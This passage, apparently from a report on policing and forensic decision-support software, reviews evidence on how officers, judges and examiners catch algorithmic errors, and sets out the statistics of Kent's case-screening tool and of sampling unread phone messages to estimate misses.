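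Officers trusted conflicting advice about 0.4 points less than advice that did not conflict, but they did not dismiss it. Their trust in it averaged nearly 5 out of 7, above the midpoint of the scale. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it, but each extra point of trust raised the odds of following it by only about 28%, and this result was barely significant (p = .045). A 0.4-point difference in trust would therefore change few decisions.

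The experiment originally included officers who received no advice, but the researchers dropped this group because it didn't fit the hypotheses they had registered. Comparing this group with the officers who received advice would have shown how often the system changed officers' minds.

More importantly for oversight, the experiment didn't treat either place as the right answer, so an officer who rejected the advice could have been correcting an error or ignoring a good suggestion. Selten and colleagues suggest that officers could correct faulty advice, which is plausible, but their experiment couldn't measure this.

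Explanations made no significant difference to trust (p = .328), though the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in trust to a rise of about 0.4 points. The explanations were short and concrete, for example that robbers often flee by motorway and that the other location would only stop them from reaching the next town. Reviewers need explanations that raise trust in correct advice and lower it in mistaken advice, and testing for this requires knowing which advice is mistaken. Earlier studies cited by Selten and colleagues found that explanations can help people spot an algorithm's mistakes, but can also persuade people to accept those mistakes.

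The College of Policing is running a survey experiment. It will be most informative if some of the advice officers see is wrong and the researchers know which.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people follow advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and disregard it otherwise, which they call selective adherence. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people gave more weight to an algorithm than to a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from software or a person.

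When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, this pattern disappeared. The Dutch tax authority had recently been caught up in a scandal over its use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert to the danger. If so, selective adherence may depend on what has been in the news. The participants weren't police officers, so the earlier finding is best treated as a warning about what could happen when, for example, software wrongly flags a suspect from a group that officers already associate with crime.

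### Officers in the street

Live face recognition provides rare field evidence of how officers respond to software, because someone then finds out whether the software was right. When the software flags a passer-by as a possible match for a wanted person, officers compare the two images and decide whether to stop the passer-by.

For their independent report on the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments and could analyse 42 alerts.

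| Officers' response | Alerts | Was the software right? |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the match not credible | 16 | Nobody checked |
| Tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 | Nobody could check |
| Stopped the person and checked their identity | 22 | Right 8 times, wrong 14 times |

These officers often overruled the system, rejecting 16 alerts (38%). Yet almost two thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the officers caught at most 53% of the errors (16 of at least 30).

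This is about as close as the field evidence comes to measuring how often officers override the software when it is wrong. It rests on few alerts and on software from 2018 and 2019, and current systems make fewer mistakes. Officers may also have accepted doubtful matches because an identity check would soon settle the question. For the police, that is a reasonable way to find errors, but it requires them to stop innocent people. Ranked queues have no similar built-in check for low-ranked messages.

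### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 members of the public to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from either AI or humans, that was wrong half the time.

Participants agreed with about 48 of the 80 pieces of AI guidance and 47 of the 80 pieces of human guidance, a difference that could easily be chance. They were more likely to agree with guidance when it was correct. Based on the published averages, they agreed with roughly 30 of the 40 correct pieces and 17 of the 40 wrong ones.

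People in an earlier study judged these faces without guidance and got about 72% right. Anyone who ignored the guidance and did equally well would therefore have rejected about 72% of the wrong guidance. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose faces that the earlier viewers tended to judge correctly, so a new group would probably have done a little worse even without guidance. Still, it suggests that the wrong guidance did more harm than the right guidance did good.

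Among people who saw AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Trust in humans made no such difference among those who saw human guidance. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. The evidence for that is rather thin, since the study measured the two attitudes with different questionnaires and found no overall difference in how often people followed AI and human guidance. The finding still gives police forces a reason to worry about officers who are enthusiastic about AI, since they may be the first to volunteer for a new tool.

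### Judges

Judges have worked with algorithmic advice for longer than most detectives have. In many American courts, software estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing, and the judge makes the decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that such advice has had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and judges often override it.

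This seems to be the opposite of what Spanish police do, but here too there is little research on when overrides make decisions better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may know something relevant that the software doesn't, such as whether the defendant has a gang tattoo, but may also respond to things that predict very little, such as the defendant's manner in court. Both would be counted as overrides. A small effect on decisions also doesn't prove that judges disregard the advice, since they may already have agreed with it.

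Disagreeing with these tools may be reasonable. Their accuracy is often measured as the chance that they give a higher score to someone who goes on to reoffend than to someone who doesn't. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. One review of six tools used before trial found values between 64% and 73%.

Judges may also find it easier than police to disagree with a risk score. They usually hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, either of whom can challenge the score, while an officer filling in the form hears no such challenge. Judge Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez in Malaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women whom VioGén rates at negligible or low risk, and sometimes sees no danger in cases it rates higher. The judge who refused Escarraman an order evidently gave the rating more weight.

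### How both biases let errors through

Whether officers have automation bias or confirmation bias affects the number of errors less than one might hope. If software gives wrong advice in 100 cases, and the mistake fits what the officer already believes in 70 of them, either bias could lead the officer to accept the wrong advice in those 70 cases.

| Officer | Wrong advice that fits the officer's view (70 cases) | Wrong advice that conflicts with it (30 cases) | Errors caught |
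|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all advice | Follows | Follows | 0 |
| Follows only advice that fits | Follows | Rejects | 30 |

The officer with confirmation bias does better here only because 30 of the 100 mistakes happened to conflict with her view. Software trained on past police decisions will tend to reproduce the assumptions behind them, so its mistakes may fit her view more often. If 95 of the 100 mistakes did, she would catch 5.

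An officer who follows advice only when she agrees with it does what she would have done anyway. She rejects the software's unexpected recommendations whether they are good or bad, so she gains only confidence from using it. Selten and colleagues similarly argue that, when developers try to remove bias from software, officers may resist a fairer recommendation because it departs from their own judgement.

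The same officer can show both biases at different times. She may judge the advice by whether it fits her theory, but when she has no theory, as with the thousandth message on a stranger's phone, she has little to go on except the score. This may help explain why the Spanish and Dutch findings differ. The Dutch researchers chose scenarios in which officers had clear expectations, and the system was new to them. Spanish officers have often only just met the woman whose risk they are assessing, and VioGén has been in use since 2007. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used reliable systems.

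The worst case for a suspect is when the software and the detective make the same mistake. In the assault outside the pub, a detective who was sure the suspect was guilty would see nothing odd in the low score on the suspect's message from the train, even if they normally distrusted software.

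## Which changes to the review task help people catch errors?

A police force can decide what appears on the screen, when it appears and who looks next, though it can do little about what an officer already believes. The best-supported change is a second examination by someone who doesn't know the first examiner's answer. Most other changes affect which mistakes people make more than how many, and nearly all take time. The evidence comes from studies using fingerprints, faces, X-ray images and word puzzles rather than phone messages.

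### Hiding scores and shuffling the list

If examiners trust the top candidate too much, a police force can hide the scores and show the candidates in random order. This is meant to keep examiners from accepting a lookalike because the software ranked it first, or overlooking a true match further down the list.

In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe how the Dutch national police try to limit examiners' errors when reviewing ranked fingerprint candidates. They warn that if 95% of matches are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. The Dutch system already hid candidates' names but still showed their scores. The police were only considering removing the scores and shuffling the list, and Gibb and Riemen wanted more research first.

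Their caution about shuffling seems right. Dror and Wertheim's examiners missed true matches about equally often at the top and bottom of a list, and White and colleagues' passport staff got about half their lists wrong even though the faces were in random order. Shuffling may remove the temptation to rely on rank, but it doesn't make two similar faces easier to tell apart.

Shuffling the list also throws away useful information. Suppose the true match is first on 95% of the lists that contain it, and equally likely to be in any other place on the rest. An examiner who works down a list of 20 and stops at the match will compare 1.5 candidates on average. On a shuffled list, the average is 10.5. If the rules require a comparison with all 20, shuffling doesn't change how long the review takes.

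If a force shuffled all 100,000 messages on a phone, reviewers would see few of the relevant ones. It could shuffle only the 5,000 above the cut-off, after pulling out anything that looked urgent. But if reviewers ran out of time after 3,000, the unread 40% would be a random selection instead of the messages the software rated least promising.

### Recording a judgement first

Forensic scientists have a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner sees things. It targets circular reasoning, in which an examiner sees a clear print from a suspect and then "finds" the same features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the procedure, which for fingerprints works like this:

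1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's print.
2. The examiner records the mark's distinctive features.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner documents any change to the original analysis, within limits on which changes the procedure allows.

According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards this approach partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield in the Madrid bombings case. The Dutch fingerprint system enforces a similar order by withholding the candidate's print until the examiner has analysed the mark.

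An expanded version also covers other kinds of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A detective following this order would watch camera footage before reading witness statements.

There is better evidence that case information can influence examiners than that withholding it prevents errors. In an experiment that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. That is a good reason to withhold such information, but it doesn't show how many errors this would prevent in casework.

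A reviewer could mark each message as relevant or irrelevant before seeing its score, then see the score and change the answer if it seemed wrong. The system would keep both answers, so a supervisor could see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing a score, and in which direction. A supervisor can't get this information from acceptance rates like Spain's.

But message reviewers, unlike fingerprint examiners, need the facts of the case, so the force should withhold only the software's rating. Reviewers would still know that the software had rated every message they read fairly highly, because lower-rated messages wouldn't reach them.

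### A second examiner

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Some pairs came from the same person, and the others were difficult lookalikes that the researchers found by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people. An average of 23 examiners saw each pair, so the researchers could work out how often a second examiner would have corrected the first.

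Examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1%. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examination would have exposed all six.

Examiners wrongly excluded people far more often than they wrongly matched them. When both prints came from the same person, examiners excluded that person in 7.5% of comparisons. Of the 169 examiners, 85% made this error at least once, although 65% said they were unaware of ever having made one since their training.

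A second fingerprint examiner would have caught most of the wrong exclusions. A single examiner wrongly excluded 5.3% of all same-person pairs, including those with marks too poor to compare. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both have wrongly excluded 0.85% of these pairs, so the second would have caught about 84% of the first one's errors. The figure would have been about 95% if examiners' errors had been unrelated, but some prints mislead nearly every examiner. In one pair with a badly distorted print, 15 of 18 examiners ruled out the right person.

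These figures are estimates from overlapping tests. The researchers didn't run second examinations as a working procedure, and the examiners knew they were taking part in a study. Results in a busy office could be worse.

Second examiners could be much worse at catching errors if they know what the first examiner decided. Many laboratories recheck identifications but not exclusions, so an examiner who receives a case to verify can guess that the first decision was an identification. Ulery and colleagues recommend sending a mixture of decisions for checking. Gibb and Riemen add that a colleague may mention how easy a case is when handing it over, and that a junior examiner may hesitate to contradict a senior one.

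The Dutch police separate the work more strictly. When a search produces a likely match, two more examiners compare the prints without seeing each other's work. They still aren't completely blind, because marks seem to reach them only after someone has nominated a match, and they presumably know this.

Checking exclusions takes a lot of work because there are so many. In the example of the phone with 200 relevant messages, a second reader would have to go through the roughly 4,800 messages the first reader had marked irrelevant. At five seconds per message, this would take nearly seven hours. If the second reader caught 84% of the misses, as in the fingerprint study, they would find about 15 more relevant messages. That would be worthwhile in a murder case, but few forces would have time to do it for every phone.

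Rereading the same queue can't reveal the 20 relevant messages below the cut-off. Agreement between the two readers might reassure a court, but it is not evidence about messages that neither of them saw.

The Dutch police partly address the risk that a fingerprint search will leave the right person off its candidate list. When a search finds no match, a second examiner marks up the print's features again and runs a new search. If that fails, a third examiner does the same. Each search can return different candidates, so the later examiners may see someone who wasn't on the first list. Similarly, a second detective could search a phone by keyword or by the time of the offence instead of rereading the first detective's queue.

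### Why people miss rare items

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an early visual search experiment, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

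People miss rare targets partly because they come to expect nothing, so they need more evidence before they report one. They also lose concentration. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

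In the phone example, only 3.6% of the messages above the cut-off are relevant. A ranked queue also puts most of these near the top, so they become rarer as the reviewer tires. Shuffling would at least spread them evenly, which is perhaps a better argument for it than reviewers' bias toward top-ranked items.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software helps people spot rare mismatches between faces. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 (10%) showed two different people. They judged each pair first without help and then with the output of a real face recognition system, which was right about every pair. The researchers told them that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

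People who saw the system's scores and people who saw only its verdicts improved by about the same amount. Nobody got every pair right, although anyone could have by copying the system. The verdict-only group was more inclined to say "match", and so made more mistakes on the rare pairs that mattered most. People who saw scores changed their answers less when the system was close to undecided, while those who saw only verdicts became as confident about the doubtful pairs as about the clear ones.

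In Stewart and Kukucka's study, random scores changed how alike faces looked to people, which is a reason to hide a score until the reviewer has answered. But if the software then gives its opinion, a score may do less harm than a verdict alone.

The experiment also showed a weakness in having reviewers record their own judgement first. The two groups gave different answers even before seeing the system's output for a pair, evidently because what they had seen on earlier pairs had changed how they judged the next one. Once a reviewer has worked with the software for a while, their first answer is therefore less independent than it looks.

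It is less clear how much rare targets reduce people's accuracy when software helps them. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 78 people judge whether pairs of faces matched, with AI advice, when 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Accuracy didn't differ significantly, though people again leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare. However, each set had 40 pairs, so the 10% and 5% sets contained only four and two mismatches, too few to rule out a real effect.

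In another of their experiments, adding similarity scores to the AI's verdict raised accuracy by about one percentage point overall. The scores helped only when the AI was right, so they didn't help people notice its errors.

### Known test items

A police force can add items to the queue that it already knows the correct answers to. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the fake threats make targets appear more often, give screeners feedback and let managers measure screeners' performance.

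For a police queue, measurement is probably the greater benefit. The share of test items that a reviewer recognises is an estimate of reviewer sensitivity, and it also gives an estimate of how many relevant items the reviewer has seen:

relevant items shown ≈ relevant items found ÷ share of test items recognised

Suppose a supervisor adds 50 relevant test messages to the 5,000 and the reviewer recognises 45 of them, or 90%. The reviewer also finds 162 real relevant messages. Dividing 162 by 0.9 gives an estimated 180 real relevant messages among those shown, so the reviewer has probably missed about 18. With only 50 test messages, the reviewer's true sensitivity could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, so that total could be between about 169 and 206.

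The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test items resemble real messages. A fake threat that uses the wrong names or slang will stand out, and a reviewer who spots it may still miss a real one. A realistic fake could end up in the evidence against a real person, so a force would have to keep test messages in the review software, separate from the data it took from the phone, and remove them before anyone relied on the results. Relevant messages from closed cases might be more realistic than invented ones, but they would need careful editing to fit.

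Adding 50 test messages would do little to keep reviewers alert, because it would raise the share of relevant messages only from 3.6% to 4.6%. Raising the share to half would take 4,640 test messages and nearly double the reading. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

Short bursts of practice may work better. One group of researchers tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a short burst of searches with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* reports that the benefit carried over into later searches for rare targets. A detective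 might do a ten-minute exercise full of relevant messages before returning to the queue. A few more false alarms would matter little if a colleague checked every message the detective marked, but they would be a serious problem if a false alarm led straight to an arrest.

Test items can also expose false identifications. In the filler-control method, an examiner compares the mark with the suspect's print and with other prints that are known not to match, so picking one of the others is an obvious error. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* reports an experiment with people acting as fingerprint examiners. They matched the suspect's print to the mark in 27% of trials with this method and 48% with the usual one. The method made them more cautious but no better at telling true matches from false ones.

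### Explanations and other forms of advice

Software can also give reasons for its advice, in the hope that reviewers will notice when the reasons are bad. Selten and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to Dutch officers' trust. Drawing on research at the Netherlands Police Lab for Artificial Intelligence, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in their chapter *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that a well-designed explanation is one of several influences on whether officers rely on advice appropriately. Ideally, the explanation gives officers grounds to follow the advice, reject it or check it against something else.

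A useful explanation for a ranked message might therefore point to something the officer can verify, such as an earlier message that explains a nickname. An explanation such as "High threat score because of aggressive language" only repeats the ranking in words.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting \[this\] fundamentally biased system*, tested four versions of a mock system that predicted where crime would happen. The versions explained their predictions with text, pictures, both or neither. The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. None of the explanations helped people trust the system only when they should. Combining text and pictures raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions, but this is weak evidence about police because the 12 officers were split between the four versions.

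The form of the advice may matter more than the reasons given for it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, analysed the answers of 290 members of the public who decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

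Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. But people who got recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people with no AI, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much of it to accept a theme as people with no AI. People who knew more about the task did it better, but recommendations still led them to accept themes on less evidence.

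A lower standard isn't always bad. People without recommendations were reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations partly offset their caution. An officer doing a first pass through a phone should probably mark doubtful messages as relevant, since someone can discard them later. An examiner deciding whether a face belongs to a suspect needs a higher standard. A force that measured only overall accuracy would miss the change in standard in both cases.

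Another approach is to make people consider that the software might be wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people judged an AI's answers to difficult questions with two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

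That is still promising for oversight, whose purpose is to catch the software's errors. A review tool could show a reason a message might matter beside a reason it might not. Reviewers would have more to read, and the tool could only show an innocent explanation if the software had generated one or an officer had supplied it.

In a second experiment, asking people to do their own research was less successful. Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after looking things up online, even when those answers were wrong. An officer told to "verify" a high-ranked message may likewise look for evidence that supports the ranking and find some. It would be safer to ask for a specific check that could prove the software wrong, such as whether the suspect was in prison on the date of the offence.

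Simply telling reviewers to ignore the software is unlikely to work. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people did better when the AI's answer was right than when it was wrong, even though researchers had told them to disregard it.

### Better reading of fewer items

Any change that slows reviewers down also moves the cut-off up the queue, so they read fewer messages unless the force adds staff. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got a plain recommendation. If reviewers slowed down that much, they would read about 3,000 messages in the time they now spend on 5,000.

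Suppose the top 3,000 messages contain 160 of the 200 relevant ones. Even if reading more slowly let reviewers catch every relevant message in that group, they would find 160, two fewer than the 162 they found by reading 5,000 messages at 90% sensitivity. If the ranking put nearly all the relevant messages in the top 3,000, slowing down would be well worth it. A force can't tell whether slowing down would help without checking what lies below the cut-off, for example by taking a random sample.

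A blind test of a fingerprint laboratory shows that examining candidates more carefully can achieve little when the search often fails to list the right person. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre based at Iowa State University, reports that examiners made no false identifications, and only two false exclusions when the database search returned the right person. But the right person was among the top ten candidates for only 41.7% of the prints they searched, even though the person who left each print was in the database.

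## How can investigators estimate what the software missed?

The only direct method is to draw a random sample of the items below the cut-off and have someone examine each one fully. If 1% of a large sample is relevant, about 1% of the unexamined items probably are too. Kent Police has done this with reported crimes, and lawyers do it with documents.

Reviewers can't estimate what the software missed by checking more carefully above the cut-off. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, with an argument that applies to any ranked queue. Suppose two phones hold the same messages, ranked in the same order, but nothing below the cut-off matters to the case on one phone and everything below it matters on the other. A reviewer who reads only the top 5,000 messages would make the same decisions about both phones, so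 those decisions can't reveal which phone it is.

### How Kent scores a case

Kent's tool for minor assaults and public order offences, the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, excludes domestic abuse, hate crime and more serious assaults. McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)*, give the points that each fact about a case adds:

| Fact | Points |
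|---|---|
| There is a named suspect | 3.46 |
| The victim supports a prosecution | 2.39 |
| There is forensic evidence | 1.90 |
| Police heard about it within 28 days | 1.61 |
| There is evidence from police officers | 1.41 |
| There is CCTV evidence | 0.68 |
| The case is linked to others | 0.63 |
| There is a cooperative witness | 0.38 |

The software converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

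score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6.76 − points))

Here e is a constant, about 2.72. Kent set the cut-off at 0.5, which a case reaches with 6.76 points.

A promptly reported assault with a named suspect and a victim who supports prosecution scores 0.67, so it goes forward. If nobody can name the attacker, the score is only 0.15, even with CCTV and a cooperative witness. An officer who followed up the footage might have identified the attacker. A case with a named suspect, CCTV and a witness also scores too low to go forward if the victim is too frightened to support a prosecution. The tool's second set of questions can still send some of these cases to a supervisor.

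To work out the points, the researchers compared 482 solved cases from 2016 with 522 unsolved ones (the paper's abstract swaps the two numbers). A case counted as solved if it ended in a charge, a caution, a community resolution or a penalty notice. They ignored anything police learned after the initial investigation, because the tool wouldn't have that information when it scored a case. They also left out two weaker predictors (who reported the crime and whether the victim had been drinking) because they thought it would be unfair to treat drunk victims differently.

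Nearly half of the cases in this sample were solved, compared with about 12% of the larger set it was drawn from. A score of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean a 67% chance of solving the case. In the tool's first six months of live use, police solved 175 of the 3,427 cases it sent forward, or 5%.

### The reported 3% error rate

McFadzien and colleagues then tested the tool on 931 other cases from 2016.

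| Tool's advice | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | 113 | 176 | 289 |
| Don't allocate automatically | 26 | 616 | 642 |

The tool selected 31% of the 931 cases for investigation and missed 26 cases that were solved. The paper reports this as 3% false negatives, which is the share of all cases. The missed cases were 4% of the 642 cases below the cut-off (the elusion rate) and 19% of the 139 solved cases.

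The 3% figure makes the tool look better than it is because police solved few of the cases. By the same calculation, a tool that rejected every case would have a false-negative rate of only 15%, even though it would have missed every solved case.

The test also relied on which cases police had solved in 2016, which may differ from those they could have solved. HMICFRS's *Overall summary* of its 2022 inspection of Kent Police reported that the force was missing opportunities for positive results because investigations were poor or officers hadn't collected evidence. If officers gave up too early on a promising case and the tool rejected it, the test would count that rejection as correct.

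Once the tool was in use, the force learned even less about what the tool missed. A few low-scoring cases were solved anyway, mostly because new evidence emerged, often CCTV or a suspect's name. Others might have been solved if an officer had looked for such evidence.

### Investigating cases whatever their score

McFadzien and Sherman (2021), in *Hold them or fold them*, report a much better test. Kent Police sent 788 randomly selected cases for full investigation, including 428 that the tool would have screened out. Police solved 19 of the 360 cases the tool would have kept and three of the 428 it would have screened out.

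These results support two quite different descriptions of the tool. The intervals below, calculated with a standard exact method, show the true rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of screened-out cases that police solved | 3 of 428 (0.7%) | 0.1% to 2.0% |
| Share of solved cases that the tool would have screened out | 3 of 22 (14%) | 3% to 35% |

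A manager deciding where to send officers might care more about the first figure. Police had to investigate about 143 low-scoring cases for each one they solved, compared with 19 recommended cases, which is a strong argument for using the tool. The second figure matters more for estimating how many offenders would escape punishment because of the tool.

Both intervals are wide. If Kent closed 10,000 similar cases, the estimate would be about 70 solvable ones, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 200. The tool's recall could be anywhere from 65% to 97%. Estimating recall to within about five percentage points would take around 185 solved cases, which would require more than 6,600 full investigations at the rate in this test.

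McFadzien and Sherman say the tool was more accurate than in its original tests three years earlier. The share of solved cases it missed fell from 19% to 14%, but with only 22 solved cases, that drop could easily be chance. The elusion rate fell much further, from 4% to 0.7%, but police were solving far fewer cases overall, 3% instead of 15%. In both tests, police solved low-scoring cases about a quarter as often as the average case.

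The study's abstract doesn't say whether investigators knew which cases the tool would have rejected. If they knew, they may have put less effort into those cases, making the tool look safer than it was. With full effort they might have solved six of the 428 instead of three, in which case the tool would have missed 6 of 25 solved cases, or 24%. Hiding the recommendation only partly solves this, because an experienced detective can see that a case has no named suspect. A force could also compare the hours officers spent on high- and low-scoring cases.

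McFadzien worked for the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing, which builds these tools, and Kent Police supported the research financially. Even so, few forces have run this kind of test, which could show that their software performs badly.

### What "solved" leaves out

A case counts as solved if it ends in a penalty notice. Otherwise it counts as a failure, even if the investigation helped the victim, for example because officers found out that the suspect was also threatening the neighbours or put a frightened victim in touch with support. HMICFRS's *Overall summary* of its 2023 inspection of Kent says that victims are more likely to have confidence in an investigation when they receive regular updates. HMICFRS also found that the force didn't always assess whether victims needed extra support.

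Closing cases early has some merit, though. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing argues that when police are honest with victims about crimes they are unlikely to solve, they avoid promising too much and can concentrate on referrals and support. A victim may prefer hearing this early to waiting three months for the same answer.

A force could measure some of these effects by investigating a random half of its low-scoring cases and closing the others as usual, after the normal checks for vulnerable victims. It could then compare how satisfied the two groups of victims were and how many reported another attack within a year. Counting only solved cases can't show whether closing cases did any harm.

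### Sampling unread messages

In an elusion test, lawyers sample the documents their software rejected. In the earlier example of a phone with 100,000 messages, reviewers read the top 5,000 and found 162 relevant ones. The 95,000 unread messages included another 20 relevant ones, but the force doesn't know that.

An officer now reads a random sample of 1,000 unread messages. The chance that it contains none of the 20 is:

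(1 − 20 ÷ 95,000)^1,000 ≈ 81%

So the officer will probably find nothing. To know how reassuring that is, the force has to ask how high the elusion rate could be without making such a result very surprising. If the elusion rate is *r*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen messages are all irrelevant is:

(1 − r)^n

By convention, statisticians often treat a chance below 5% as small enough to rule a rate out. The highest rate still in contention is therefore the one for which this expression equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

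n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *r* is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r. This leaves:

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a sample of 1,000 messages with no relevant ones rules out only elusion rates above about 0.3%. The 95,000 messages below the cut-off could therefore still include about 285 relevant ones, more than the 162 that reviewers found above it.

The table shows what larger and smaller clean samples would rule out. The reading times assume five seconds per message.

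| Messages in a clean sample | Reading time | Most messages that could be missing | Chance of a clean sample if 20 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 minutes | 950 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 hours | 285 | 81% |
| 3,000 | 4.2 hours | 95 | 53% |
| 14,250 | 20 hours | 20 | 4% |

To limit the possible misses to about 20, the officer would have to sample about 14,250 messages and find none relevant. That is nearly three times as many messages as the reviewers read. If 20 are missing, a sample that large will almost certainly contain some of them, and the officer would find about three. The best estimate would then correctly be 20 missing messages, but up to 49 would still be plausible.

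When a sample contains relevant messages, the 3 in the rule rises to about 4.7 for one message, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Finding one relevant message in a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of 95 missing, with up to about 450 possible. A sample of this size can't produce an estimate near 20, because finding one relevant message raises the estimate from 0 to 95.

Elusion tests work much better when relevant items are common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of software that selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. If a sample of 300 from the other 70,000 contains no relevant sentences, the software could still have missed up to 853. But if 100 of 500 sentences sampled from the selected group are relevant, that group must contain at least about 5,000 relevant sentences. The two samples show with 95% confidence that the software's recall is at least 85%. This method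 might be similarly useful in a fraud investigation with thousands of relevant documents, but it won't be for a phone with only one alibi message on it.

The force must choose the cut-off and the sampling rules before anyone looks at the sample. If an officer finds a missed message and adjusts the software to catch others like it, the old sample can't show how well the new version works, so the force needs to draw a new one.

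### Cheaper checks and what they assume

A better sampling method can reduce this work only so far unless the force assumes something about where the missed messages are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on how many messages an officer must read. For this phone, an officer using any method that can reliably rule out 20 or more misses when there are none must read at least 4,500 unread messages on average, about a third of what simple random sampling needs.

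Investigators can reasonably assume that relevant messages are more common just below the cut-off than further down. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed messages are in the next 5,000, and the other five are scattered among the last 90,000. An officer who samples 2,000 messages from the first group and 1,000 from the second would expect to find about six relevant ones. An officer who spread the same 3,000 evenly across all 95,000 would expect to find fewer than one.

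This is a good way to discover that the cut-off is too high, but it is much less useful for showing that nothing is missing. Even if a sample of 1,000 from the last 90,000 messages contains nothing relevant, there could still be 270 relevant messages among the 90,000. The software may also have put an unusual message, such as the one from the train in the pub case, near the bottom. A force can therefore divide the unread messages by something other than score. It might sample more heavily from messages in a second language, or read everything the suspect sent on the night of the assault.

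Another option is to search the phone again by a different method and see how much the results overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate is:

total relevant messages ≈ found by first search × found by second search ÷ found by both

Suppose a second officer searches by keyword, contact and date without knowing what the first review found. The officer finds 60 relevant messages, 49 of which the first review had also found. The first review found 162 in all, so the estimated total is 162 × 60 ÷ 49, or about 198, close to the true figure of 200.

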